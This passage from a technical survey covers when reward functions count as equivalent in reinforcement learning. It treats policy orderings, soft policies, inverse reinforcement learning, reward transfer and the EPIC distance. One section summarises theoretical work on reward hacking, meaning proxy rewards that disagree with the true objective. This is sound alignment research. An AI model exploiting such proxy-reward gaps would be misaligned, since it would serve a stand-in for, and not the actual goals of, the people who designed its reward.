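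When the robot searched on a low battery, it received 2 for success nine times in ten and −3 for a dead battery otherwise, an average of 1.5. A reward of 1 for success and 6 for a dead battery has the same average, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. The new reward is higher for failure than for success, so it reverses a preference between two trajectories. But every policy keeps the same expected return, because the robot can choose only whether to search, not how the search turns out. If it could influence how often the battery died, doing so would be a separate action, and the new reward would have to preserve that action's average too.

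Skalse and colleagues left the exact set of transformations that preserve the policy ordering to future work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate from the same year that two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. The potential may now vary between starting states, since the policy does not affect the starting state.

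This criterion requires more than ranking the acts in the same order. Suppose the agent in tell-or-lie can also dodge the question, and the rewards are 1 for telling the truth, 0 for dodging and −1 for lying. Raising the reward for dodging to 0.5 keeps the three acts in the same order but changes the policy ordering. An agent that flips a coin to choose between telling the truth and lying used to do as well as one that always dodges, and now does worse. To preserve the policy ordering, the reward for dodging must stay exactly halfway between the other two, just as the utility of hiking was fixed at 0.7 for the person who valued it the same as a 70% chance of the beach.

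### Equal soft policies

The Boltzmann-rational policy, a common soft policy, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where A* is the advantage under an optimal policy. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions would be equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches an optimal one.

In tell-or-lie with the original two actions, the truth has an advantage of 0 and a lie has −2. At β = 1 the agent tells the truth with probability

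1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881.

If we double both rewards, the advantage of lying becomes −4 and the probability of the truth rises to 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.982. With the second designer's rewards of 0 and −1, that probability is 0.731. All three rewards order the policies in the same way, but they produce different soft policies. Scaling the rewards has the same effect as scaling β, so the original reward at β = 2 also gives 0.982. We can therefore infer the scale of an agent's reward from its soft policy only if we know β.

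Skalse and colleagues prove that, at a fixed β, two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither transformation changes the advantages, so neither changes the policy. Conversely, anyone who knows β can recover the advantages from the policy's action probabilities, and the advantages determine the reward up to these two transformations. In tell-or-lie, for example, the logarithm of 0.881/0.119 is 2, which is the gap between the two actions' advantages.

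The same result holds for the maximal causal entropy policy, which maximizes expected return plus a bonus for randomness with weight 1/β. Its action values account for its own future randomness, whereas the values in the Boltzmann-rational formula assume optimal choices later. In tell-or-lie, both policies give 0.881 because the current act doesn't affect later steps.

### Equal sets of optimal policies

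The loosest criterion requires only that the same policies be optimal. It allows everything that preserves the policy ordering, and a good deal more. Skalse and colleagues define R₂ as an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ on states such that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

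If Ψ gives the values of states, the left side is the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The inequality means no action does better than Ψ(s), and the equality condition means the originally optimal actions reach it. Ψ is therefore the optimal value function of the new reward, and the optimal actions are the same as before.

The definition also shows how to construct a reward function with a given set of optimal actions. We can choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, except that a state where an episode has ended must have 0. Each optimal action then gets an average reward of exactly Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and every other action gets any smaller average. In settle-or-wait, settling is optimal and ends the episode, so its reward must equal Ψ(open). The reward for waiting must be less than Ψ(open) − 0.9Ψ(open), which is a tenth of the reward for settling.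 If the reward for settling is 1, a waiting bonus of 0.05 therefore keeps settling optimal, while the earlier bonus of 0.2 was too large.

With three acts, the recipe allows changes that can alter the ordering of policies. If telling the truth earns 1, dodging and lying may each earn anything below 1. Rewards of 1, −1 and 0 for truth, dodging and lying have the same optimal policy as rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but only the first set ranks an agent that always lies above one that always dodges.

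The criterion needs to compare the whole set of optimal policies. If two rewards only had to share one optimal policy, a reward of zero everywhere would match every other reward, since all policies are optimal under it. Such a criterion would not sort rewards into classes, because the zero reward would match both a reward for honesty and a reward for lying, which do not match each other.

### A partial order of criteria

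Not all the criteria can be ranked from strict to loose. The table below includes the Q-function of a fixed policy, which determines the reward up to S′-redistribution alone. This follows from the Bellman equation, in which the average reward for each state and action equals its Q-value minus the expected discounted Q-value at the next step. The Q-function and the average rewards therefore determine each other.

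| What must be equal | Shaping, potential 0 at every start | Shaping, same potential at every start | Any shaping | Positive scaling | S′-redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of trajectories | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Q-function of a policy | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Preferences over lotteries | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Soft policy at fixed β | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
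| Policy ordering | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Set of optimal policies | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows have the same entries, but the set of optimal policies also stays the same under the other optimality-preserving transformations. A "no" means the transformation changes the result in general, though it may be harmless in particular cases.

Neither returns nor the Q-function is finer than the other. Giving the robot's low battery a potential of 5 changes the Q-function but leaves every return the same, while adding a bonus for a dead battery changes returns but not the Q-function. Lottery preferences and soft policies are also incomparable. Doubling the rewards in tell-or-lie changes the soft policy but no preference between lotteries, while redistributing the robot's search reward changes lottery preferences but not the soft policy. All four criteria are finer than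 the policy ordering, which is finer than the set of optimal policies.

The table assumes that rewards may depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the state and action, it has one value for each state-action pair, so S′-redistribution cannot change it and the Q-function determines it completely. Shaping is still possible in an averaged form, which adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for each state and action.

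### Policies as vectors

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a geometric picture that shows why exactly three transformations preserve the policy ordering. For each state and action, let Fπ(s, a) be the discounted count that Grześ used, the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. These visit frequencies form a vector with one entry per state-action pair. If R(s, a) is the reward averaged over next states, the expected return is the dot product of the two vectors:

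J(π) = Σ R(s, a) Fπ(s, a), summing over all states and actions.

In tell-or-lie, an agent that tells the truth with probability p has visit frequencies of 10p for telling the truth and 10(1 − p) for lying. Multiplying these by their rewards of 1 and −1 and adding the results gives 20p − 10, as before.

With dodging as a third act, the vector has three entries that are at least 0 and add up to 10. The policies fill a triangle whose corners are constant honesty, constant dodging and constant lying. A reward divides this triangle into parallel lines of equal return, like contour lines on an evenly sloping hillside. Two rewards rank the policies the same way exactly when their contour lines are parallel and their slopes rise in the same direction. Raising the reward for dodging from 0 to 0.5 rotates the lines. Doubling all three rewards only makes the slope steeper, and adding the same number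 to all three only raises the whole hillside evenly.

In general, the match between departures, arrivals and starts in Grześ's proof gives one equation for each state x:

Σ Fπ(x, a) = μ₀(x) + γ Σ τ(s, a)(x) Fπ(s, a),

where the left sum runs over actions, the right sum over states and actions, and τ(s, a)(x) is the probability of moving to x. These equations confine the vectors to a flat region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The reward vector has |S||A| entries, so there are |S| directions in which it can change without affecting how the return varies across the region. Those are the directions of potential shaping, which has one free number per state.

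S′-redistribution does not change the reward vector, because the vector contains only averages. Shaping moves the vector at right angles to the region of visit frequencies, and scaling changes its length. None of the three transformations changes the direction in which the reward points along the region, and this direction determines how policies are ranked.

Every point in the region belongs to some policy, which we can recover by dividing Fπ(s, a) by the total visits to s. But averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally give the point halfway between them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of two policies in a hallway, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Averaging their visit frequencies corresponds to picking a direction once and keeping to it, while an agent that follows their averaged action probabilities chooses again at every step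 and wanders back and forth.

### Rewards that never strictly disagree

Equal policy ordering requires two rewards to rank policies identically, including ties. A weaker condition is that no policy is strictly better than another under one reward and strictly worse under the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call such a pair of rewards unhackable. They study whether a designer can safely optimize a proxy, a stand-in for the reward the designer really cares about.

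They find that the relaxation adds almost nothing. If two rewards never strictly disagree about any pair of policies, then either they order the policies the same way or at least one of them is trivial, meaning it gives all policies the same expected return. The theorem holds for any dynamics, provided there are finitely many states and actions and every state is reachable. It applies to policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and the set of policies being compared must contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies sufficiently close to it.

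The proof is geometric. Each reward has a contour line through any given policy in the open set. If the two lines cross, they form a wedge in which the return rises under one reward and falls under the other. A small enough step into the wedge reaches another policy in the set, which one reward ranks above the original policy and the other ranks below it. So the lines must coincide, and the returns must rise on the same side, since otherwise the rewards would disagree about almost every pair. Because returns are linear in the visit frequencies, agreement near one policy extends to all policies. In higher dimensions, planes or hyperplanes replace the lines, but the argument is the same.

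The condition on the set of policies is essential. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and a proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot makes each choice with certainty, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, because ignoring one room can turn a difference into a tie but can't reverse it. If the robot can choose randomly, the rewards can disagree. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time earns an expected 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy.

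Skalse, Howe and colleagues also prove that, for a finite set of policies, every reward has a non-trivial partner that orders the policies differently but never strictly disagrees with it. They gradually turn the reward vector until it points the opposite way. Every strict preference reverses along the way, and the first to reverse must pass through a tie. At that point, the new reward's ordering differs from the original only by the tie.

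One of their examples has two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of these policies come from some reward, because the policies' visit frequencies lie in a plane. As the reward's direction rotates through a full circle in that plane, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, and the order changes only at those 12 ties.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite result by requiring that the visit frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one direction along the line, rank them in the other, or make them all equal, so two non-trivial rewards either have the same ordering or strictly disagree. In the original tell-or-lie example, the policies differ only in how often they tell the truth, so every reward scores honesty higher, scores lying higher, or scores them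 the same. This is why the example needed a third act to separate the policy ordering from the set of optimal policies.

The theorem still applies if we keep only the policies within some small distance of the best return, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. A designer therefore can't rule out disagreements just by assuming that a competent learner will end up with a good policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches the same conclusion with a more general proof. The proof compares how two expected returns change with small changes in the action probabilities, so it also covers cases where the dynamics differ and the reward stays the same.

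Under the theorem, every disagreement counts, however small, and whether or not training would ever lead an agent to the policies involved. For example, raising the reward for dodging from 0 to 0.001 creates a strict disagreement, but only between policies whose original returns differ by less than 0.01 on a scale from −10 to 10. Skalse, Howe and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict for this reason, and suggest counting a disagreement only if the true returns differ by more than a chosen amount.

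## What behaviour reveals about a reward, and what carries over

The comparisons so far started from two written reward functions, but often nobody has written down even one. An experienced driver can't put a number on every manoeuvre, and a biologist who studies a foraging animal sees only where it goes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that how accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. If the aim is to make a car imitate the driver, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as it produces the right driving, but it isn't acceptable if the aim is to learn what the driver cares about.

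Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so even unlimited recordings of behaviour narrow the reward down only to an equivalence class. This is called partial identifiability. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised the problem in 2000, when they formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour, as long as an optimal agent may break ties as it likes.

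We can exclude the zero reward by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, so that any action it never takes must be worse. The class of rewards that fit the behaviour is still large, partly because an optimal agent reveals little about the states it avoids. Suppose a commuter always takes the highway and never the road through the village. Her driving puts an upper limit on how much she values the village, since she would take the detour if the café there were good enough. Any value below that limit fits her behaviour. The limit can also change because, as Skalse and colleagues note, a high reward in an unvisited state fits the behaviour if the step into that state has a negative reward large enough to cancel it.

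### A reward made from the policy

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions gives away more. Consider the soft policy that maximizes expected return plus a bonus for randomness, with β = 1, and call an agent that follows it soft-optimal. If rewards depend on the state and action, its values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions.

The agent takes action a with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms gives

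log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The right side is the agent's reward plus potential shaping in its averaged form, with V as the potential. So the logarithm of the policy, which an observer can estimate by counting actions, is in the same class as the agent's own reward. It also explains the behaviour. If log π is the reward and V = 0 everywhere, then Q = log π, and the sum of exp Q over actions is the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1. Its logarithm is 0, which matches V = 0, and the agent takes each action with its original probability.

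The equation also shows that the class has no other members. If a reward R′ produces the same policy with values V′, then log π also equals R′(s, a) + γE[V′(s′)] − V′(s). Setting the two expressions equal gives R′ = R + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = V − V′.

In tell-or-lie, the soft-optimal agent tells the truth with probability 0.881 and lies with probability 0.119. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.127 and −2.127, which are the original rewards of 1 and −1, each lowered by 1.127. With only one state, shaping can only shift both rewards by the same constant, so the gap of 2 between them remains.

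Every soft policy has a log-policy reward, so we learn little by finding one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting rewards of this form to demonstrations is the same problem as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. The fitted reward therefore contains the same information as the fitted policy.

Agents with different rewards can behave identically. For example, an agent might stand in a hallway where the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the garage. Each room has a single exit, which ends the episode. One agent gets a reward of 1 in the kitchen. Another gets 0.9 for going through the left door and nothing in either room. With a discount of 0.9, the left door is better by 0.9 for both agents, and if they are soft-optimal, both choose it 71% of the time. Recordings of their behaviour therefore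 can't show which agent is rewarded for being in the kitchen and which for going through the left door.

### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached this point earlier. In 1987 John Rust modelled how a manager decides when to replace bus engines. Such choices look partly random to an outsider, so his model adds a random shock to the payoff of each option. The manager sees the shocks but the economist doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale and mean zero, this model leads to the same equations as soft optimality. Choice data therefore can't distinguish an agent that always picks the best option given these hidden shocks from one that values randomness. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices of this kind determine the payoffs only up to a potential on states.

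Economists handle the remaining freedom with a normalization, a rule that picks one member of the class. The usual rule fixes the reward of one action in every state, the anchor. A study of shoppers, for instance, might use buying nothing as the anchor. If the anchor has reward 0, the equation for the log-policy becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s),

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. This has exactly one solution, and knowing V gives the rewards of all the other actions. For example, if we anchor lying at 0 in tell-or-lie, then V = 0.9V + 2.127, so V = 21.27. The reward for the truth is −0.127 + 0.1 × 21.27 = 2.

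van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend the rule. An analyst can fix the average reward in each state under any reference policy. Setting the plain average of the two acts in tell-or-lie to 0 gives rewards of 1 and −1, which happen to be the original ones. They also show that some questions need no normalization. The difference in expected return between two policies is the same for every reward in the class, so the log-policy reward is enough to compute it, provided that the dynamics and the discount stay as they were.

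Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which choices the model can describe. This is true in the environment where the data came from, but not necessarily in others. If we anchor the right door and the exits from both rooms at 0, the normalized reward gives 0.9 to the left door, so an agent that only wants the kitchen appears to like turning left. This reward predicts the agent's choices correctly until the rooms are swapped, when it wrongly predicts that the agent will still go left.

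### Demonstrations and comparisons

Instead of watching an agent, an observer can ask a judge which of two courses of events is better. A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only an order. One who does make mistakes can reveal more, if the mistakes follow a known rule. In a common model, the judge prefers the second trajectory with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. With β = 1, the judge prefers a return of 3 to a return of 2 in 73% of cases, and a return of 9 to a return of 4 in more than 99%. A faultless judge would give the same answer every time in both cases. The error rate therefore measures the size of the gap.

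This advantage depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and on unlimited data, with many judgements of each pair. If a judge errs in one case out of ten, however large the difference in reward between the two options, the judgements reveal only the order of the options.

How much comparisons reveal about the reward also depends on what the judge compares. Shaping changes the returns of all whole trajectories from the same starting state by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Fragments can begin and end anywhere, so comparing them can reveal shaping. If the judge can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, the error rate gives the reward of that transition. But if all the fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes none of the comparisons.

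The table lists what each source leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. It omits the rewards of transitions that can never occur in the environment, which no source can reveal.

| Source | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps its actions optimal where it goes and other actions worse there |
| Demonstrations by a soft-optimal agent, β known | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
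| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | Shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling, and in some processes any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, β known | Nothing |

Almost all of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine which choice is best when the results depend on chance.

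Two sources with different gaps can complement each other. An observer who has both choices between lotteries and a soft policy with known β can rule out scaling and S′-redistribution, so the only remaining ambiguity is shaping with the same potential at every initial state. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar gaps within one environment, and they suggest using data from several.

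### Narrowing the class

Swapping the kitchen and the garage separates the two agents at the doors. The one that wants the kitchen switches to the right door, while the one that likes turning left carries on as before. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021, as Skalse and Abate report, that data from several environments can narrow the class for soft-optimal agents in this way. If two rewards on states and actions explain the behaviour in both environments, their difference must be a shaping term in each. There must then be potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ with

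γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s) for every state and action,

where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in the first and second environment. If the environments differ enough, only constant potentials satisfy this, and the reward is fixed up to an added constant.

Changing the discount can also distinguish the two rewards. If the discount drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the left door is better by only 0.5 for the agent that wants the kitchen, because the kitchen is one step away. That agent then takes the left door 62% of the time, down from 71%. The agent that likes turning left gets its reward immediately, so it stays at 71%. Outside a simulation, though, an observer can rarely adjust how patient an agent is. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount as known, because estimating it from choices requires additional assumptions or other data.

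With only one environment, an observer can still add assumptions about which rewards are likely. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose reward changes over time, as when an animal explores, gets thirsty and later heads home. This makes the ambiguity worse because every time step has its own potential. Their algorithm searches for the reward with the fewest changes that explains the policy. They tested it on a 25-cell grid, with 50-step runs and five reward changes. Given the exact policy, it found all five. With limited data it found too few, averaging 1.1 from 200,000 recorded trajectories and 3.5 from a million, and it did not find all five every time until it had eight million. More data cannot show that the reward with the fewest changes is the true one, because the others in the class explain the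 policy equally well.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how fast reward estimates improve with more demonstrations, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. So does the part of the mismatch between the expert's and imitator's trajectories that comes from limited data. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement required a hundred times as much data instead of ten times. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors. But these rates cover only the combinations of weights that affect behaviour. If a combination amounts to shaping, more demonstrations don't reduce the uncertainty about it.

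### When the planner is unknown

The results above assume that the observer knows the planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. People don't follow any such rule exactly. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer can learn if they have to infer both the planner and the reward from the same behaviour.

An agent that always tells the truth may be a perfect planner that gets 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie. It may also be a perverse planner, which always picks the worst action, with those two rewards reversed. Or it may follow a fixed rule to tell the truth and have a reward of zero. All three explanations fit every observation, but the agent wants to be honest in the first, wants to lie in the second and wants nothing in the third. An observer who knew the agent was soft-optimal could at least tell which act had the higher reward, but an observer who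 doesn't know the planner can't tell even that.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem. In Skalse and Abate's summary, a learner that favours jointly simple planners and rewards will always have degenerate solutions available. This is because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description. A realistic account of human planning, with its habits and biases, is much longer than any of the three above.

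One reply is that observers know more than the behaviour shows. An observer who assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones can rule out the perverse planner immediately. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, since their argument concerns what an observer can learn without such assumptions. The practical question is how accurate the assumptions have to be. Researchers have based some of them on findings from psychology, for example that people discount the future hyperbolically or avoid risk. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the planner caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. However, Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inference.

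Another reply is to learn the planner separately from the reward. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into considerable practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human planning will be free of error, so they ask how much error an inference can tolerate.

### Taking a reward somewhere else

Engineers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulation, and use it in another. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the true reward ranks A over B over C, but the learned one ranks A over C over B. The mistake is harmless as long as the agent can reach A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent chooses C, the worst of the three under the true reward.

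Whether demonstrations could have prevented this depends on the demonstrator. An optimal expert always chooses A, which shows nothing about how B and C compare. Suppose instead that the expert is soft-optimal with β = 1 and that A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The expert then chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, which shows that B is better than C, and by how much. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, in general, if an intervention removes some actions but leaves the dynamics and the discount unchanged, the log-policy reward correctly predicts how a soft-optimal agent chooses among the rest. But a more competent expert must be observed for longer to learn what to do when the best option is gone, since at β = 5 the expert chooses C only about once in 22,000 times.

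Changes in the dynamics cause a deeper problem. Skalse and colleagues consider learning methods that cannot detect S′-redistribution, which includes every method whose data can be computed from a Q-function, and so every method that learns from the policies of optimal or soft-optimal agents. Let τ₁ be the dynamics during learning and τ₂ the dynamics during use, and write down any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Their theorem is that some reward R₂, which such a method cannot distinguish from the true reward, satisfies

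E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a), averaging over s′ under τ₂,

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

The can-collecting robot shows why. Its reward for searching on a low battery averaged 1.5 when nine searches in ten succeeded, and −0.5 when an older battery let only half of them succeed. We want a reward that still averages 1.5 with the old success rate but averages 10 with the new one. If x is the reward for success and y the reward for a dead battery, we need

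0.9x + 0.1y = 1.5 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 10.

The solution is x = −0.625 and y = 20.625. This reward fits everything the robot did with the good battery, but it makes running flat very desirable with the worn one.

The theorem concerns which rewards fit the data, but a learning method need not pick such an odd one. The theorem also allows rewards of any size. If the success rate drops only from 0.9 to 0.89, an average of 10 requires rewards of −83.5 for success and 766.5 for a dead battery. So a method that keeps rewards within a plausible range is somewhat protected against small changes, though less against large ones.

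A judge's comparisons of trajectories, with noise of the known form, would also expose the altered reward, because the judge sees successes and dead batteries separately. These comparisons cannot rule out shaping, but shaping on transitions preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. The reward remains undetermined for transitions that never occurred during learning but become possible later.

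The theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to states and actions removes the extreme freedom but does not guarantee transfer, as the example of the two doors shows. While the left door always led to the kitchen, a reward of 0.9 for taking the left door and a reward of 0.9 for arriving in the kitchen by either door were given on exactly the same occasions. Once the kitchen has moved to the right, the first reward still sends the agent left, while the second sends it right.

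### Rewards on states alone

One response is to let the learned reward depend only on the state, so that it cannot attach to the door. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine built this idea into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018. Their method trains two components against each other. A classifier tries to tell the expert's transitions from a learner's, while the learner changes its policy to make its transitions look like the expert's. In Kang's account, the classifier assigns a transition the probability

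D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

of coming from the expert, where π is the learner's current policy. The function g is supposed to become the reward, and h is supposed to absorb the shaping. The learner's own reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s), so it maximizes f plus a bonus for randomness.

If the training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than guess. D is then ½, which means that f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. So the method arrives at the log-policy reward again, and whether it has found anything that transfers depends on whether g and h split it correctly. Kang shows that they do, up to a constant, under four conditions:

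- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the dynamics are deterministic;
- every state can follow some other state or itself, and chains of links join all states, where two states have a link if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state;
- the training reaches its exact end point.

The condition on links can fail in very simple cases. The kitchen and the garage have a link, because both are one step from the hallway, but neither has a link to the end of the episode. The agent's choices show that the kitchen is worth 1 more than the garage, but not how either compares with ending the episode at once. The rewards might be 1 and 0, or −1 and −2. Adding a third door that leads straight out of the house with a reward of 0 would leave the kitchen as the best choice in the first case but make the new door the best choice in the second.

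Random transitions cause a different failure. The value of f depends on which state comes next, but the log-policy does not, so often no choice of g and h makes them equal. In 2024 Zhan and colleagues replaced h(s′) with an estimate of its average over the next states, which makes a match possible. Kang points out that the split between g and h may still not be unique. A unique split requires dynamics varied enough that only a constant potential has the same average after every action.

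The first condition is the most limiting, because it rules out rewards that score actions. In tell-or-lie, g and h are two constants, so f is the same for the truth and for a lie and can't match log-policy rewards of −0.127 and −2.127. Letting g depend on the action as well would fix this, but then the method could again put the whole reward on the left door. The restriction that helps a reward transfer is therefore also an assumption that the agent cares about where its acts lead and not about the acts themselves.

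Shehab and colleagues found an exception to researchers' usual view that state-only rewards are better suited to transfer. Their agent had one reward for being at home and another for being at the water, with weights that changed over time. They learned rewards in an open grid and then changed the dynamics, either by blocking some moves or by adding sticky cells where the agent stays put with probability 0.8. They compared two methods that learn state-only rewards with their own, which searches for a reward that uses as few features as possible and can depend on the action. The scores below are log-likelihoods of trajectories from an agent that pursues the true reward, so a score closer to zero is better.

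| Policy in the new grid | Blocked moves | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Optimal for a state-only reward that changes over time | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a state-only reward that stays constant | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

When moves were blocked, both inferred state-only rewards did worse than imitation, which keeps the old policy. The comparison favours the method with few features, because the true reward had only two features and one of the other methods could not represent a reward that changes over time. The true reward depended only on the state, so the lack of a reward on actions does not explain why the state-only methods failed.

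## Measuring the distance between two rewards

The criteria so far only determine whether two rewards are equivalent. A reward learned from data is almost never exactly equivalent to the true reward, so its user needs to know how far off it is. The usual test, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train a policy on the learned reward and score that policy under the true one. This takes a lot of computation, and a low score may come from failed training instead of a bad reward. A high score is evidence only about the environment in which the policy ran. Measuring the distance between the reward functions themselves would avoid these problems, but the measure has to ignore differences that don't change the objective.

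### Why plain numerical distance fails

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of whether two reward functions count as the same objective. A reward function on finitely many transitions is a list of numbers, so we can compute this distance by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. In settle-or-wait, settling has a reward of 1 and waiting 0. Multiplying both by 100 gives a reward function that is 99 away from the original, although the objective is the same. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for settling are only 0.02 apart, but the first makes it best to settle at once and the second makes it best to wait forever. Skalse and colleagues note that, in general, a reward function can be arbitrarily far from a positive multiple of itself, and arbitrarily close to its negative if its values are small enough.

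Shaping causes a similar problem. A potential of 2 on "open" changed the two rewards to −1 and −0.2, about 2 away from the original. A reward of zero for both choices, which favors neither, is only 1 away.

The shortest distance between two equivalence classes is not a useful measure of how much their rewards differ. Each class contains versions of its reward scaled down almost to zero, so any two classes come arbitrarily close to each other.

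A useful distance has to be zero between rewards in the same class. Such a distance is a pseudometric if it is also symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The inequality helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in once, within some small distance ε of the true reward. The distance from any learned reward to the true one is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus ε.

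The distance should also bound the regret, which is how much return under the true reward an agent loses by following a policy chosen for the other reward. Without such a bound, this loss could be large even when the distance is small.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

The method that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020 is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step is canonicalization, which maps every reward in a class to one chosen representative, so that shaping no longer affects the comparison. The user picks one probability distribution over states and one over actions. Let S and S′ be independent random draws from the first and A a random draw from the second. The canonicalized reward is

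C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The three averages remove any potential without anyone having to know what it was. Suppose that a designer has shaped R with a potential Φ, and let m be the average of Φ over the chosen states. The four terms on the right then change by these amounts:

- R(s, a, s′) by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s);
- γR(s′, A, S′) by γ²m − γΦ(s′), on average;
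- −R(s, A, S′) by Φ(s) − γm, on average;
- −γR(S, A, S′) by γm − γ²m, on average.

The changes add up to zero, so the shaped reward and the original have the same canonical form.

In the settle-or-wait example, suppose the reward depends only on the state and action, and the two states ("open" and the end) are equally likely, as are the two actions. Canonicalization then turns both the original rewards and the ones shaped with a potential of 2 into 0.275 for settling and −0.275 for waiting.

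The second step compares two canonicalized rewards over a coverage distribution, which gives every transition a weight, such as its frequency in recorded data. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under these weights, the Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance D is 0 for rewards that rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change D, because it does not change their correlation.

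The central theorem bounds the regret. Let π₁ and π₂ be optimal policies for R₁ and R₂. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of R₁ as a root mean square. The number K expresses the coverage condition. K times the weight of a transition must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If one of the policies makes a transition with weight zero, no K is large enough and the guarantee lapses. Equal weights for all transitions always satisfy the condition, with K at most |S|²|A|. The dynamics do not appear in the bound, so it also applies to environments that nobody has tried yet, provided that the coverage is adequate there.

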